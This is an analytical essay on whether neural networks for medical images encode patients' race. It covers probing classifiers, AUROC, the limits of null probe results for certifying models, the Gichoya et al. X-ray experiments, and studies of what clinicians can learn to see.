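# Race in medical images and the limits of probes: can a test show that a model has no hidden encodings?

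## The question, and what a probe measures

Neural networks can predict a patient's self-reported race from a chest X-ray in which a radiologist sees no sign of it. Gichoya, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2022) showed this in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*. Their classifiers remained accurate on X-rays from hospitals that had supplied none of the training images. They note that radiologists tend to assume that race is almost impossible to identify from a scan and therefore plays no part in most imaging tasks.

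The finding matters for how hospitals check the software they use. Suppose a network that detects disease makes more mistakes for patients of one race. A radiologist reviewing its output could not spot the pattern from the images, and usually has no access to patients' demographic records. An auditor can instead look inside the network, usually with a probe, which is a small classifier trained to predict some attribute of the patient from the network's internal numbers. If the probe succeeds, the numbers contain information about the attribute. A failed probe is harder to interpret, and the question is whether it could ever justify concluding that the network carries no hidden information about race or anything else.

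Race in these studies is a social category. Gichoya and colleagues define it as a social, political and legal construct based on how others see a person and how the person identifies, and they distinguish it from genetic ancestry. In practice, the label comes from hospital records. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) took the category recorded most often across a patient's admissions, then combined the categories into four groups. Askari and Golnari (2026) point out in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* that the labels in CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays from Stanford, fold Hispanic patients into the other groups. So a network that "predicts race" predicts a recorded label whose meaning varies somewhat between datasets.

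### From an X-ray to a list of numbers

A digital X-ray is a grid of brightness values, 50,176 of them at the common input size of 224 by 224 pixels. A disease-detecting network passes the grid through many layers, each of which does arithmetic on the previous layer's output. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, studied a typical network with 14 outputs for labels such as pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). Its second-to-last layer produces 1,024 numbers for each image. For each label, the final layer, which they call the prediction layer, multiplies each of those numbers by a weight specific to that label, adds up the results and converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1.

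The list of 1,024 numbers is the image's representation, or embedding, and the network computes all 14 outputs from it. A training algorithm adjusted the network's weights, and thereby the representation, to make the outputs match the disease labels. Nobody specified what any of the numbers should stand for, or whether the representation should keep or discard information about race.

Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large model that someone else has trained on broad data, instead of training such a network from scratch. They reuse the foundation model's representation for their own tasks, so any information about patients in that representation is passed on to every task built on it.

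### How to train a probe

The word "probe" in this sense comes from Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). The paper compares probes to thermometers that take readings at many points in a network without changing it. Each reading tests whether that part of the model contains any information about a given factor.

To ask that question about race, a researcher first freezes the network so its weights can't change. She runs many X-rays through it and stores the 1,024 numbers for each one next to the patient's recorded race. Then she divides the patients, rather than the images, into a training group and a test group. The collection that Kim and colleagues used has 230,697 images from 60,518 people, nearly four each. If one person's X-rays were in both groups, a probe could score well by detecting that person's pacemaker or crooked rib.

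Next she fits the probe on the training group. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the representation,

s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₁₀₂₄h₁₀₂₄ + b,

where the h's are the network's numbers and the w's and b are the probe's own. For a two-way label it turns s into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Fitting means choosing the 1,025 adjustable values so that the probabilities match the recorded labels as closely as possible. For a linear probe this is a convex problem, as Alain and Bengio mention: the search cannot get stuck in a solution that is merely the best in its neighbourhood. Last, she applies the finished probe to the test patients and records how well it does.

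A linear probe can miss information that a nonlinear probe would find. Suppose two of the network's numbers, h₁ and h₂, are each +1 or −1 with equal chance. They always have the same sign for patients in group A and opposite signs for patients in group B. Neither number alone gives any information about the group, and no weighted sum of the two separates A from B better than guessing. But their product, h₁h₂, is always +1 for A and −1 for B. An MLP probe, which is a small nonlinear network, can learn that product or something equivalent, but it has many more values to fit. One of the MLP probes that Askari and Golnari trained has a hidden layer of 256 units. On a 768-number representation with a yes-or-no label, such a probe has about 197,000 values to fit, where a linear one has 769. With that many values, it can memorise its training patients, so a score on those patients would mean little.

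In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) writes the result of a probing experiment as a function of the original network, its training data, the probe, and the data used to train and test the probe. People usually quote the score as if it depended only on the network.

### AUROC

Nearly all of these studies measure performance by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a probe outputs the probability of "Black" for six test patients, three recorded as "Black" and three as "White". The Black patients get 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the White patients get 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Of the nine possible pairs of a Black and a White patient, the Black patient has the higher score in all but one (0.4 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89.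 Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ordering gives 1.0. The race classifiers of Gichoya and colleagues scored between 0.91 and 0.99 on X-rays.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so nobody has to pick a cut-off above which a patient counts as "Black". A classifier also can't get a high AUROC just by always choosing the most common group, though it can get high accuracy that way. In the CheXpert sample that Glocker and colleagues used, 78 per cent of scans come from White patients, so a classifier that labelled every scan "White" would have an accuracy of 78 per cent but an AUROC of 0.5.

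### In the image, encoded, used, unequal

Four different claims travel under the heading "AI can see race", and each needs its own evidence.

One claim is that medical images contain information about race, meaning that some method can predict race from the pixels. Gichoya and colleagues showed this by training classifiers to predict it.

Another is that a particular model encodes race, meaning that some probe can predict it from the model's representation better than chance. Anything a network encodes about race from the X-ray alone must have been in the X-ray, because layers cannot add information. Alain and Bengio give the formal version, the data processing inequality. If the representation Z is computed from the image Y and has no other source of information about race X, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y), where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The representation can contain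 less information about race than the image does, because layers discard a great deal. A disease network could in principle lose the information about race somewhere between the 50,176 pixels and the 1,024 numbers.

A model uses an encoded attribute if changing or removing that attribute would change the model's output. Suppose a representation has two numbers, h₁ tracking fluid around the lungs (effusion) and h₂ tracking race, and the prediction layer computes 3h₁ + 0h₂. A probe would predict race perfectly from h₂, but changing h₂ would not change the effusion score. Glocker and colleagues conclude that a successful probe is a necessary but not sufficient condition for use, like a diagnostic test with 100 per cent sensitivity and unknown specificity. The point about specificity is sound, but the figure for sensitivity is generous because it assumes that a probe never comes back negative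 when the model does use the information.

Finally, a model may show a subgroup gap, a difference between patient groups in error rate or accuracy. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a gap can arise. The model may be worse at ranking sick patients above healthy ones in one group, perhaps because the training data contained few patients from that group. Or it may rank patients equally well in both groups but give one group higher scores. Suppose everyone in group B scores 0.1 higher than a comparable patient in group A, and the hospital treats any score of 0.5 or above as positive. A healthy patient who would have scored 0.45 in group A scores 0.55 in group B and becomes a false positive, even though the AUROC is the same in both groups. A gap does not by itself show that the model uses race, because the groups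 may differ in age, in how sick they are or in how their images were made. A model that does use race may also show no gap, because the effect of using race may cancel some other difference between the groups.

Kim and colleagues describe how fairness research has tended to treat these claims as a causal chain, in which the model encodes race, the encoding biases its predictions, and the biased predictions produce the gap. Methods that remove demographic information from a representation act on the first step and rely on the other two being real.

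### Two inferences from silence

The chain concerns what follows when information is present. It is harder to see how anyone could show that information is absent, and people have relied on two arguments for its absence.

One mistake is to conclude that a signal is absent because no person can see it. This assumes that an image can contain only human-legible signals, meaning features that a competent person can notice and name. Alain and Bengio illustrate the mistake by comparing a photograph of a lion with the same file printed as hexadecimal digits. The digits contain at least as much information as the picture, but only the picture would help someone standing in front of the lion. What people can make out depends on their eyes and training as well as on what the data contain.

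The other inference is that if no probe finds the information, the model does not encode it. Researchers on language models used to draw this conclusion openly. Belinkov quotes Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema, who wrote in 2018 that "low accuracy suggests this information is not represented in the hidden state". In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write instead that a low score suggests either that the information is absent or that the probe is not expressive enough. They approve of using probes to audit a model for sensitive information, but they list the conclusion "not encoded" among the improper uses of a low score. This is awkward for auditors, because their clients hope for that conclusion.

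Part of the difficulty is that "no hidden encodings" is a claim about every possible probe. If a model encodes race whenever *some* probe can predict it, then a model on which every possible probe fails does not encode race, by definition. But an auditor tries only a few probes, and has to infer from their failure that all the others would fail too. The theory of failed probes covers how far mathematics can justify that inference.

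The X-ray finding refutes only one of the two arguments, that whatever people cannot see is absent. It does not refute the argument from failed probes. If anything, it supports the use of trained classifiers, since one succeeded where people did not. Refuting the argument from probes would require a case in which a reasonable probe fails although the information is demonstrably there.

A check can be good evidence even if it guarantees nothing. If 100 of 200 networks encode race, and a probe detects 90 per cent of the encodings and gives a false alarm on 5 per cent of the clean networks, it will come back negative on 105 networks: 10 that encode race and 95 that do not. A negative result therefore cuts the probability that a network encodes race from 50 per cent to under 10. If the probe detects only 20 per cent of the encodings, with the same false alarm rate, it will come back negative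 on 175 networks, 80 of which encode race, and the probability is still about 46 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show that the strength of a negative result depends on how often the probe misses an encoding that is there. Researchers can't learn that rate from a single negative result, so they have to measure it on models whose contents they already know.

### What a certificate would have to name

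A certificate is stronger than this kind of evidence. It is a test result that justifies a stated bound on what a model encodes. One might read: "For adult inpatients at this hospital, no linear probe predicts recorded race, Black or White, from the 1,024-number layer of this network with an AUROC above 0.55, at 95 per cent confidence."

A probe needs labels, so it can only test for an attribute that someone has recorded. Belinkov lists the need to choose the property in advance as one of the method's limits. Even if probes showed that a model did not encode race, sex or age, it could still encode an attribute that nobody thought to record, so no number of such results could show that it has no hidden encodings.

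The population matters because racial and ethnic groups are unevenly distributed across hospitals. In Lotfinia and colleagues' chest X-ray test set, all 552 Hispanic or Latino patients came from one hospital, while 1,082 of the 1,407 Asian patients came from another. A probe trained on the pooled data could get part of its score from detecting which hospital took the image. A bound that holds at one hospital may also fail at another.

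The layer matters because a network can be probed in many places. A vision transformer, a common type of image model, cuts the picture into small squares and computes a list of numbers for each square, plus a summary list for the whole image. Developers often keep only the summary. *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* (Muthyala, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small lesion can be missing from the summary but still readable from the lists for the squares. A probe that finds nothing in the summary therefore does not rule out an encoding elsewhere in the network. The class of probes also matters because a bound on linear probes does not limit nonlinear ones, as the example of the two matching signs shows.

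The certificate also has to state a tolerated error, meaning how much predictability it allows, because no finite test can show that an AUROC is exactly 0.5. Askari and Golnari handle a similar problem with an equivalence test. They treat a correlation as nil only if its whole 95 per cent confidence interval lies between −0.1 and 0.1, and they set a separate limit on how much variation it explains. They were testing whether strong demographic encoding makes it easier to tell that a patient was in the training data, but the method can also be used for probes. Near 0.5, the standard error of an AUROC is roughly √((m + n + 1)/(12mn)) for m patients in one group and n in the other, with one image each. With 100 patients in each group and a measured AUROC of 0.52, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.44 to 0.60. That is a null result, but it fails the 0.55 bound because the true value could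 easily be higher. With 10,000 patients in each group and the same AUROC, the interval runs from about 0.51 to 0.53, so the network passes even though the probe does detectably better than guessing.

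## Studies that predict race and other attributes from images

The claim that medical images contain information about race rests mainly on one large study, in which Gichoya and colleagues trained ordinary image classifiers to predict recorded race.

### The 2022 experiments

Their three chest X-ray collections held about 680,000 images in all. They came from Boston (MIMIC-CXR, 53,073 patients, 17 per cent Black), Stanford (CheXpert, 65,400 patients, 5 per cent Black) and Emory University in Atlanta (90,518 patients, 47 per cent Black). The classifiers chose between Asian, Black and White. The researchers left out Hispanic patients, whose ethnicity the hospitals had recorded inconsistently, and groups too small to analyse.

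The training method was standard, with nothing specific to race, and a student could repeat it. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), the preprint of the same study, reports using three common network designs and off-the-shelf code. The networks were first trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and then on 10 to 20 passes through X-rays shrunk to between 224 and 320 pixels a side.

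The scores are AUROCs for one group against everyone else. For Black patients, and the network design that the researchers carried from hospital to hospital, they were:

| Trained on | Tested on Boston | Tested on Stanford | Tested on Emory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.982 | 0.962 | 0.983 |
| Stanford | 0.955 | 0.980 | 0.968 |
| Emory | 0.970 | 0.973 | 0.992 |

Across all three racial groups, the scores ranged from 0.97 to 0.99 on new patients from the training hospital and from 0.91 to 0.98 elsewhere. The lowest scores were for Asian patients at Emory, in Atlanta, who are under 4 per cent of the patients there. The classifier trained in Boston did as well in Atlanta as in Boston. It would have failed in Atlanta if it had merely learned some habit of the Boston hospital, such as a label on the films from one ward. It could still have learned habits that all three hospitals share, since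 all are American academic centres.

Scores were somewhat lower for other kinds of image, where the task was only to tell Black patients from White patients. On chest CT from a lung-screening trial with 512 patients, the AUROC was 0.92 for single slices and 0.96 when the researchers averaged the predictions over a patient's whole scan. The same classifier reached 0.87 on whole scans from Emory and 0.90 on scans from Stanford. Mammograms gave 0.78 per image and 0.81 per examination, and side-view X-rays of the neck gave 0.91. For hand X-rays, taken from an atlas for judging children's bone age, the AUROC is 0.91 in one of the paper's tables and 0.87 in another, but the difference means little because the test set held only about 140 images.

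### Recorded differences between patients

Racial groups differ on average in body size, age and which diseases they have, and any of these may show in an X-ray. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, told MIT News in *Artificial intelligence predicts patients’ race from their medical images* that the team could not come anywhere close to finding a good proxy for race. They had looked for one by trying to predict race from a candidate proxy alone, without the image, and by holding a candidate constant to see whether the image classifier could still predict race.

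Body-mass index, which is computed from height and weight, predicted race in the Stanford data with an AUROC of 0.55. Whether the hospital had recorded a patient's body-mass index predicted race with an AUROC of 0.52. When the researchers split the Emory patients into four weight bands, the image classifier still scored between 0.92 and 0.99 within each band, so body-mass index does not explain its performance. Body shape could still contribute, because two people with the same index can differ in where they carry weight and in the proportions of their chests.

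To test whether disease explained the result, the team trained three kinds of classifier to predict race from the 14 labels that come with each X-ray. The best AUROC was 0.61 in the Boston data and 0.57 in the Stanford data. They also trained and tested an image classifier only on Boston X-rays labelled "no finding". Its AUROC was 0.91 for Asian, 0.95 for Black and 0.94 for White patients, about the same as on the full collection. A network that relied on labelled disease to detect race should have done badly on these X-rays. The labels are crude, though. Software extracts them from radiologists' reports, so disease that is mild, or that the radiologist did not mention, counts as "no finding", and an enlarged heart gets the same label whether the enlargement is slight or severe.

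After training on a version of the Boston data with equal disease distribution, the classifier had an AUROC of only 0.75, which is well above the 0.5 expected from guessing but fits poorly with the other results. The published paper includes this test in its summary table but does not discuss it in the main text, and the preprint's list of experiments omits it. Taken at face value, the result suggests that disease supplies a good part of the signal, which is hard to reconcile with scores of 0.91 to 0.95 among people with no labelled disease. Another possibility is that equalising the diseases meant discarding many images or showing the network an unusual mixture of them, so it learned less well. Distinguishing these explanations would require a control training set, altered to the same extent but without regard to disease.

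For mammograms, the obvious candidate was breast density, the proportion of the breast that is not fat. Density alone predicted race with an AUROC of 0.54, and density with age reached 0.61, compared with 0.81 for the images. Finally, the team combined age, sex, disease and body size for the Emory chest X-ray patients, and three kinds of classifier scored 0.64 or 0.65.

AUROC compresses differences near the top of its range, so the distance between 0.65 and 0.97 is larger than it looks. Suppose that a classifier's scores follow a bell curve of the same width in both groups. Then

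AUROC = Φ(d/√2),

where d is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.65 corresponds to a d of 0.54, and one of 0.97 to a d of 2.66, about five times as far. When several independent sources of information are combined, the squares of their d values add up. It would therefore take about 24 independent sources, each as informative as age, sex, disease and body size all together, to reach 0.97. Gichoya and colleagues leave open that many weak features together account for part of the performance. On this arithmetic, there would have to be a great many of them, or they would have to be much more informative in the image than in the hospital's records. The second seems quite likely to me to be the weaker assumption, since a record reduces a whole body to a few numbers.

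Banerjee and colleagues also considered the physical effects of hardship. If discrimination and poverty leave marks on the body that a network can detect, those marks should build up over a lifetime and make race easier to predict in older patients. They found no such trend. For Black patients, the AUROC was 0.95 under the age of 20, 0.91 between 20 and 40, and 0.93 to 0.95 in the older bands. The youngest band is weak evidence because it has only 43 test images from Black patients, but the other bands are large.

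### Degrading the image

Another set of experiments altered the X-rays themselves to find out where in the image the information lies.

Bone density was an early candidate explanation, because earlier studies had found it to be higher on average in Black than in White Americans. Gichoya and colleagues capped pixel brightness at 60 per cent of the maximum, which turns dense bone a flat grey, and trained new classifiers on the clipped images. These classifiers scored 0.96 on the Boston data and 0.94 on the Stanford data for Black patients. The brightest pixels therefore cannot be the only source of information about race, but bone could still be a source, because its outline survives the clipping. The team concede that they could not check how much bone tissue remained. The mammograms are better evidence on this point because they show almost no bone.

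In a related test, the average brightness of different tissues predicted race with an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance, although other classifiers detect race almost perfectly in the same images. Average brightness is a very crude measure and nobody would certify a model with it, but the result shows that the wrong method can completely miss a signal that is present.

The researchers separated broad shapes from fine texture with a Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves. A low-pass filter keeps only the low-frequency waves inside a circle of chosen diameter, which form the outline of the chest and heart. A high-pass filter keeps only the high-frequency waves outside the circle, which form edges and grain. With low-pass filtering, performance held up until the circle shrank to a diameter of about 10, which leaves the image very blurred. With high-pass filtering, performance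 stayed high up to a diameter of about 100, when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the image was an X-ray.

Banerjee and colleagues also tested single bands of spatial frequencies. A low-frequency band, between diameters 10 and 25, gave an AUROC of 0.86 for White patients, and a high-frequency band, between 125 and 150, gave 0.75. When they removed everything between 10 and 150, the AUROC was still 0.82. So neither shape nor texture is the only source of information about race, and no single band is necessary.

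The resolution tests support the same conclusion. The AUROC was above 0.95 at 160 by 160 pixels, about 0.79 for Black patients at 32 by 32, and 0.63 at 4 by 4. A 4 by 4 image is sixteen grey squares, too few to show texture or anatomical detail, but it can still reflect the size of the body and how much of the frame it fills. Its score is close to the 0.65 that age, sex, disease and body size gave together, so it may contain no more information about race than they do. More strikingly, finer detail keeps adding information as the resolution increases.

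Next the team divided each X-ray into nine equal patches. When they blanked out any one patch, the AUROC, here for White patients against the rest, was still 0.90 or 0.91, so a marker in one corner can't be the whole explanation. Training on a single patch gave 0.87 or 0.88 for the top row, 0.81 or 0.82 for the middle row, and 0.75, 0.60 and 0.75 for the bottom row. The published paper describes one ninth of the image as almost as good as the whole in most cases, which is fair for the top row but overstates the results for the other six patches.

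Noise and blur lowered scores more than filtering did. In the published text, AUROCs were 0.74 to 0.80 for noisy images and 0.64 to 0.72 for blurred ones, though a table in the preprint has lower values. These figures are not comparable with the filtering results, because the researchers trained new classifiers on the filtered images but tested the noisy and blurred images on a classifier trained without such images. A low score may then mean that the alteration destroyed the information, or only that this classifier could no longer detect it. The same applies to the tests on lungs alone, where a classifier trained on whole X-rays scored between 0.68 and 0.74. A classifier trained on blurred images or on lungs could well do better.

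Heat maps of the areas that most influenced the predictions showed no pattern that the radiologists could identify. Gichoya and colleagues conclude that the information is spread through the whole image and would be very hard to remove, and this follows from their experiments. They also write that AI models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different outcomes for different racial groups, but they base this on earlier reports of subgroup gaps. None of their own tests examined whether a disease model uses race. They also did not settle how much of the information comes from the way technicians take the images rather than from the patients' bodies.

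### Two earlier studies

Two earlier studies seemed to suggest the opposite. Gichoya and colleagues write that a model by Emma Pierson and others for judging arthritis from knee X-rays could not identify the patients' race. But the published study was about something else, so it is not a clean null result.

Black patients with knee arthritis report more pain than White patients whose X-rays a radiologist grades as equally severe. Pierson's team trained a network to predict reported pain directly from the X-ray, using images of 4,172 people. On a 100-point pain scale, the average gap between Black and other patients was 10.6 points. Adjusting for the radiologists' grade reduced it to 9.7, and adjusting for the network's score reduced it to 6.1. Ziad Obermeyer, who worked on the study, told MIT News that the team had found sources of knee pain that disproportionately affect Black patients and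 that radiologists disproportionately miss.

To test whether the network had just detected race and predicted more pain for Black patients, the team checked whether its score still predicted pain among people of the same race, income and education. After adjusting for these factors, one extra point of predicted pain went with 0.83 points of reported pain, compared with 0.94 without the adjustment. This shows that the network had learned something about pain besides race, but the score and the X-ray could still contain information about race.

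The published figures imply that the score did contain some information about race. If Black and other patients had had the same average score, adjusting for it would have left the pain gap at 10.6 points. For the gap to fall to 6.1, the average scores must have differed by about 5 points. The standard deviation of all the scores was about 7, so if they follow a bell curve, the pain score alone would separate Black from other patients with an AUROC of roughly 0.7. This estimate, which comes from summary figures, would be unexpected if the knees carried no race signal, but it does not show whether the network represented race as such.

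Later work on the same knee images, which come from a study with several clinical centres called the Osteoarthritis Initiative, supports this. *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (2024) reports a network that could identify the centre each image came from with over 95 per cent accuracy. Dartmouth Health describes a study in which networks "predicted" from these images whether people avoided beer (AUROC 0.73) or refried beans (0.63). According to Ocean State Media, a regional news outlet, the networks relied on race, gender, city and the model of X-ray machine. An AUROC well above 0.5 means that the images contain something correlated with the label, which may have little to do with the attribute itself.

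The other study, *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (2020), did try to predict race. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues studied 1,296 patients who had developed acute respiratory failure in a Michigan hospital. Their classifier for "Black or not" reached an AUROC of 0.66 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.54 to 0.79). Age alone gave 0.61, and they suspected that the network was mostly detecting age and other attributes correlated with race.

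Gichoya and colleagues suggest that the score was low because the Michigan network had first learned disease labels from the Boston and Stanford collections, and only its final layers were then adjusted. This explanation is not very convincing, because the same approach gave 0.96 for sex, 0.91 for obesity and 0.97 for pacemakers on the same patients. Also, Jabbour and colleagues describe training only the last layer in their heart failure experiments, while for the race classifier they mention only the starting point.

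A shortage of examples seems more likely. Only 9 per cent of the Michigan patients, about 117 people, were Black, and roughly 75 of them remained for training after the researchers set aside patients for testing and tuning. The pacemaker classifier did very well with just as few positive cases, but a pacemaker is a bright metal object, and a faint signal spread over the whole image needs more examples. Even for age, which should be easier to predict, the score was only 0.72 in Michigan, against 0.90 in the Boston data and 0.95 in the Stanford data. Gichoya and colleagues succeeded with some small collections, such as the 691 hand X-rays, but nearly half of those came from Black patients, which left more than 200 for training. The severe illness of the Michigan patients may also have played a part. Gichoya and colleagues had no access to the Michigan images, so they could not test these explanations.

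The knee study did not report a failed race classifier, and the Michigan classifier did better than guessing, so later work did not overturn a null result in either study. Later work did undermine the Michigan team's interpretation of their score, which was that race was only weakly visible, and mostly through age. There is another hint against that interpretation in their own paper. When they trained a heart-failure model on data in which race and heart failure coincided perfectly, it did worse on balanced test data than a model trained without the coincidence. The drop suggests that the network had picked up race from the images to some extent, although a classifier trained to predict race did poorly.

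With about 23 Black patients in the test set, the standard error formula for the AUROC gives a margin of about 0.12 on either side, close to the confidence interval the team reported. That interval accounts for chance in which patients landed in the test set. It was correct for the one trained classifier, but it did not cover the possibility that a better-trained classifier would score higher on the same patients. An auditor who took 0.79 as the upper limit for how well anyone could predict race from chest X-rays would have been badly wrong, because two years later the figure was 0.98.

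### Other attributes, other images

Networks can extract race and several other attributes from images, though no one expected them to. Gichoya and colleagues note that earlier studies had predicted sex, age, high blood pressure and smoking from photographs of the retina. Jabbour and colleagues predicted sex almost perfectly in all three of their collections of chest X-rays. They had guessed that the network was using breast tissue, but heat maps also highlighted the shoulder blades.

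The results on social circumstances are less impressive. In the Boston data, a classifier predicted from the X-ray whether a patient had Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes, with an AUROC of 0.70. Age alone also gave 0.70. For marital status, the X-ray gave 0.65 and age alone gave 0.58. A network that can estimate age could therefore match the insurance result without detecting any hidden sign of poverty in the chest. The result still matters for an audit, because a model with information about age also has some information about insurance.

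Models have also identified race from text. MIT News mentions a study, led by Hammaad Adam, in which models identified patients' self-reported race from clinical notes after the researchers had removed explicit references to it. Human experts could not identify it from the same notes.

*Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (Chen, Verma and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest survey so far. It used 1.3 million microscope slides of tissue from 257,322 patients of the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, covering 25 organs. Pathologists had prepared all the slides for routine diagnosis with the usual pink and purple stain. The team cut each slide into small tiles, and a frozen foundation model turned each tile into 384 numbers. A second network then learned to weigh the tiles and predict the patient's sex, age group or race. This second network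 is in effect a nonlinear probe, so the results also show what the foundation model encodes.

Averaged over organs, the AUROC was 0.83 for sex, 0.73 for age group and 0.66 for race, but results varied widely by organ. For sex, it was 0.97 for stomach tissue and 0.59 for pancreas, excluding organs that only one sex has. For race, it was highest for skin, at 0.79, and lowest for pancreas, at 0.53. The race figures are not directly comparable with those for X-rays, because they average over five categories, including a mixed "Other" group that the network identified barely better than chance. The age figures may be slightly too high, because the team divided the data by case rather than by patient, so tissue from one person could be in both the training and the test group.

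Chen and colleagues tested whether disease explains the results, and they included a kind of control that was missing for the X-ray result of 0.75. They trained the second network on small groups of cases with similar diagnoses, one case from each racial category. As a control, they repeated the training with groups formed in the same way but without regard to diagnosis. With the racial categories balanced but no grouping, the average AUROC for race was 0.644. It fell to 0.607 with random groups and to 0.594 with matched diagnoses. For sex, the three figures were 0.822, 0.702 and 0.697. Most of the fall came from the change in training method, and very little from controlling for disease. Something similar may have happened with the X-rays, but only the same control on those images could show it.

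In skin, race remained predictable at 0.73 even with matched diagnoses. One possible explanation is pigment in the outer layer, which a pathologist can see, so this signal may not be hidden. Another is that doctors take biopsies for different reasons in different groups, which would change the mix of tissue that reaches the laboratory. The study does not distinguish between these explanations. Its data come from a single hospital system with central staining and scanning, which removes some differences between laboratories but leaves it unclear whether the networks would work elsewhere.

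The pancreas gave the lowest score for all three attributes. Pancreatic tissue may contain little information about them, this foundation model may discard that information, or the second network may have had too few good examples. A score of 0.53 is compatible with each of these explanations.

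## Reader studies: what clinicians can and cannot see

The race results surprised radiologists because most believed nobody could read race from a scan. If that belief were wrong, the networks would only be doing well at something people can also do, and the results would have little to do with hidden information. Gichoya and colleagues largely took the belief as given. The main text of their paper describes no experiment in which radiologists guessed patients' race from X-rays. Others have since repeated it as fact. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), for example, call race "imperceptible to human radiologists" in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*.

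### Three radiologists and a linear probe

For *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) picked 480 chest X-rays from the Boston collection, with equal numbers for each sex, age band and racial category, so 120 came from Black patients. Three radiologists at the University of Washington, each with more than ten years' experience of chest imaging, had to choose a sex, an age band and a race (Asian, Black, White or other) for every image. They worked separately, saw only the images, had no practice at the task and were not told how many patients of each kind to expect.

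The study compared the radiologists with a linear probe on CheXzero, a foundation model trained on X-rays paired with radiologists' written reports. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.92 for sex, 0.94 for identifying patients aged 18 to 40, and 0.78 for identifying Black patients. The radiologists did fairly well on sex, much worse on age, and only marginally better than guessing on race.

The test did not contradict the belief about race, but it involved only three people from one department. The probe's published margins of error, about 0.01 or less on either side, are too small. With 120 Black patients and 360 others, the usual approximation gives a margin of about 0.05, so the probe's true score could be nearer 0.73, which is still far better than guessing.

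The comparison was uneven, though, because the probe had learned from labelled examples and the radiologists had seen none. Yang and colleagues withheld practice on purpose. That is the right design for finding out whether clinicians would notice race in ordinary work, but it does not show what they could learn to see. CheXzero allows a fairer comparison without the probe. Because the model learned from text as well as images, a researcher can check which of several sentences, such as "The patient's race is Black", best matches an X-ray, using no labelled examples. This method scored lower than the probe but still better than guessing for most groups.

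The answer format also cost the radiologists something. A probe outputs a graded score, and AUROC rewards it for ranking doubtful cases in the right order. A person who must pick one label can't show that she was nearly sure about one patient and torn about another. If the AUROC comes from yes-or-no answers alone, it equals the average of two rates: the share of Black patients she labels Black and the share of other patients she does not. On the bell-curve model, a reader whose private judgement was as good as the probe's 0.78 would get at most

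Φ(d/2) = Φ(0.55) ≈ 0.71,

where d = 1.09 is the separation that corresponds to 0.78. So the format could explain a shortfall of 0.07, but a score close to 0.5 needs another explanation.

Lack of practice is a plausible explanation, and the results for age support it. Every radiologist has studied how bones and blood vessels change with age, yet these three estimated age poorly. Yang and colleagues note that radiologists normally get a patient's age and sex from the medical record and have no reason to estimate them. The form also offered an age band of 0 to 18, although the Boston collection contains no children, so the readers could choose a wrong band that the probe's training would have ruled out.

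### Teaching people to see it

Nobody in that study tried to teach the radiologists to recognise race. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) at the University of British Columbia did try to teach people to recognise sex from photographs of the retina. A network trained on about 1.8 million images could already tell male from female retinas with an AUROC of 0.97, but ophthalmologists had never learned to tell them apart.

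The team trained its own network on a much smaller collection, and it scored 0.66 and 0.73 on two sets of new images. They then examined heat maps of its decisions and photographs that an algorithm had altered to push the network's prediction towards male or female. The male versions had thick, vessel-like tubes and a sharper edge to the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. These pictures suggested 14 measurable differences, which the researchers treated as hypotheses to test. Nine appeared in 100 new images, and five of those appeared again in another 400. Male retinas had longer blood vessels with more branches and more branching points, more vessel area in the upper outer quarter, and a darker ring around the optic disc.

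All five differences are small. The largest, in the number of branching points, was 0.3 standard deviations, which on its own would give an AUROC of about 0.58. A doctor could easily look at thousands of retinas and miss it.

Next, 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal images picked the male photograph from each of 100 male-female pairs. The share of correct choices in such a test is an AUROC, so the human and network scores can be compared directly. The ophthalmologists got 51.6 per cent right and the others 52.0 per cent. Everyone then trained for about 15 minutes, with a short presentation on the differences and 50 practice pairs with the correct answer shown each time. On another 100 pairs without feedback, the ophthalmologists got 65.9 per cent and the others 66.2 per cent, as good as the team's own network on one of its two test sets.

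The first result was a good null result by the usual standards. The 95 per cent interval for the ophthalmologists' average score, calculated from the spread of their scores, runs from about 49 to 54 per cent, so the experiment ruled out all but a very slight ability. The result was correct for the ophthalmologists before training, but it no longer applied to them a quarter of an hour later, after they had been trained.

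The experiment had no comparison group that only practised, so it can't separate the effect of the five named differences from the effect of seeing 50 answers. Either way, people learned to use a signal that they had just failed to detect. Years of looking at retinas gave the ophthalmologists no advantage, before or after the training. Delavari and colleagues compare this with an older study of people who sort day-old chicks by sex, a job reputed to need long experience. The hard part was finding out what to look for, since novices performed about as well as the professionals once researchers had identified one telling feature and explained it.

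This qualification is often left out. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns*, a 2025 paper on diabetic retinopathy, states that ophthalmologists cannot detect sex in retinal images above chance. The claim is apparently based on this same experiment, but the paper does not add that they could do it after training.

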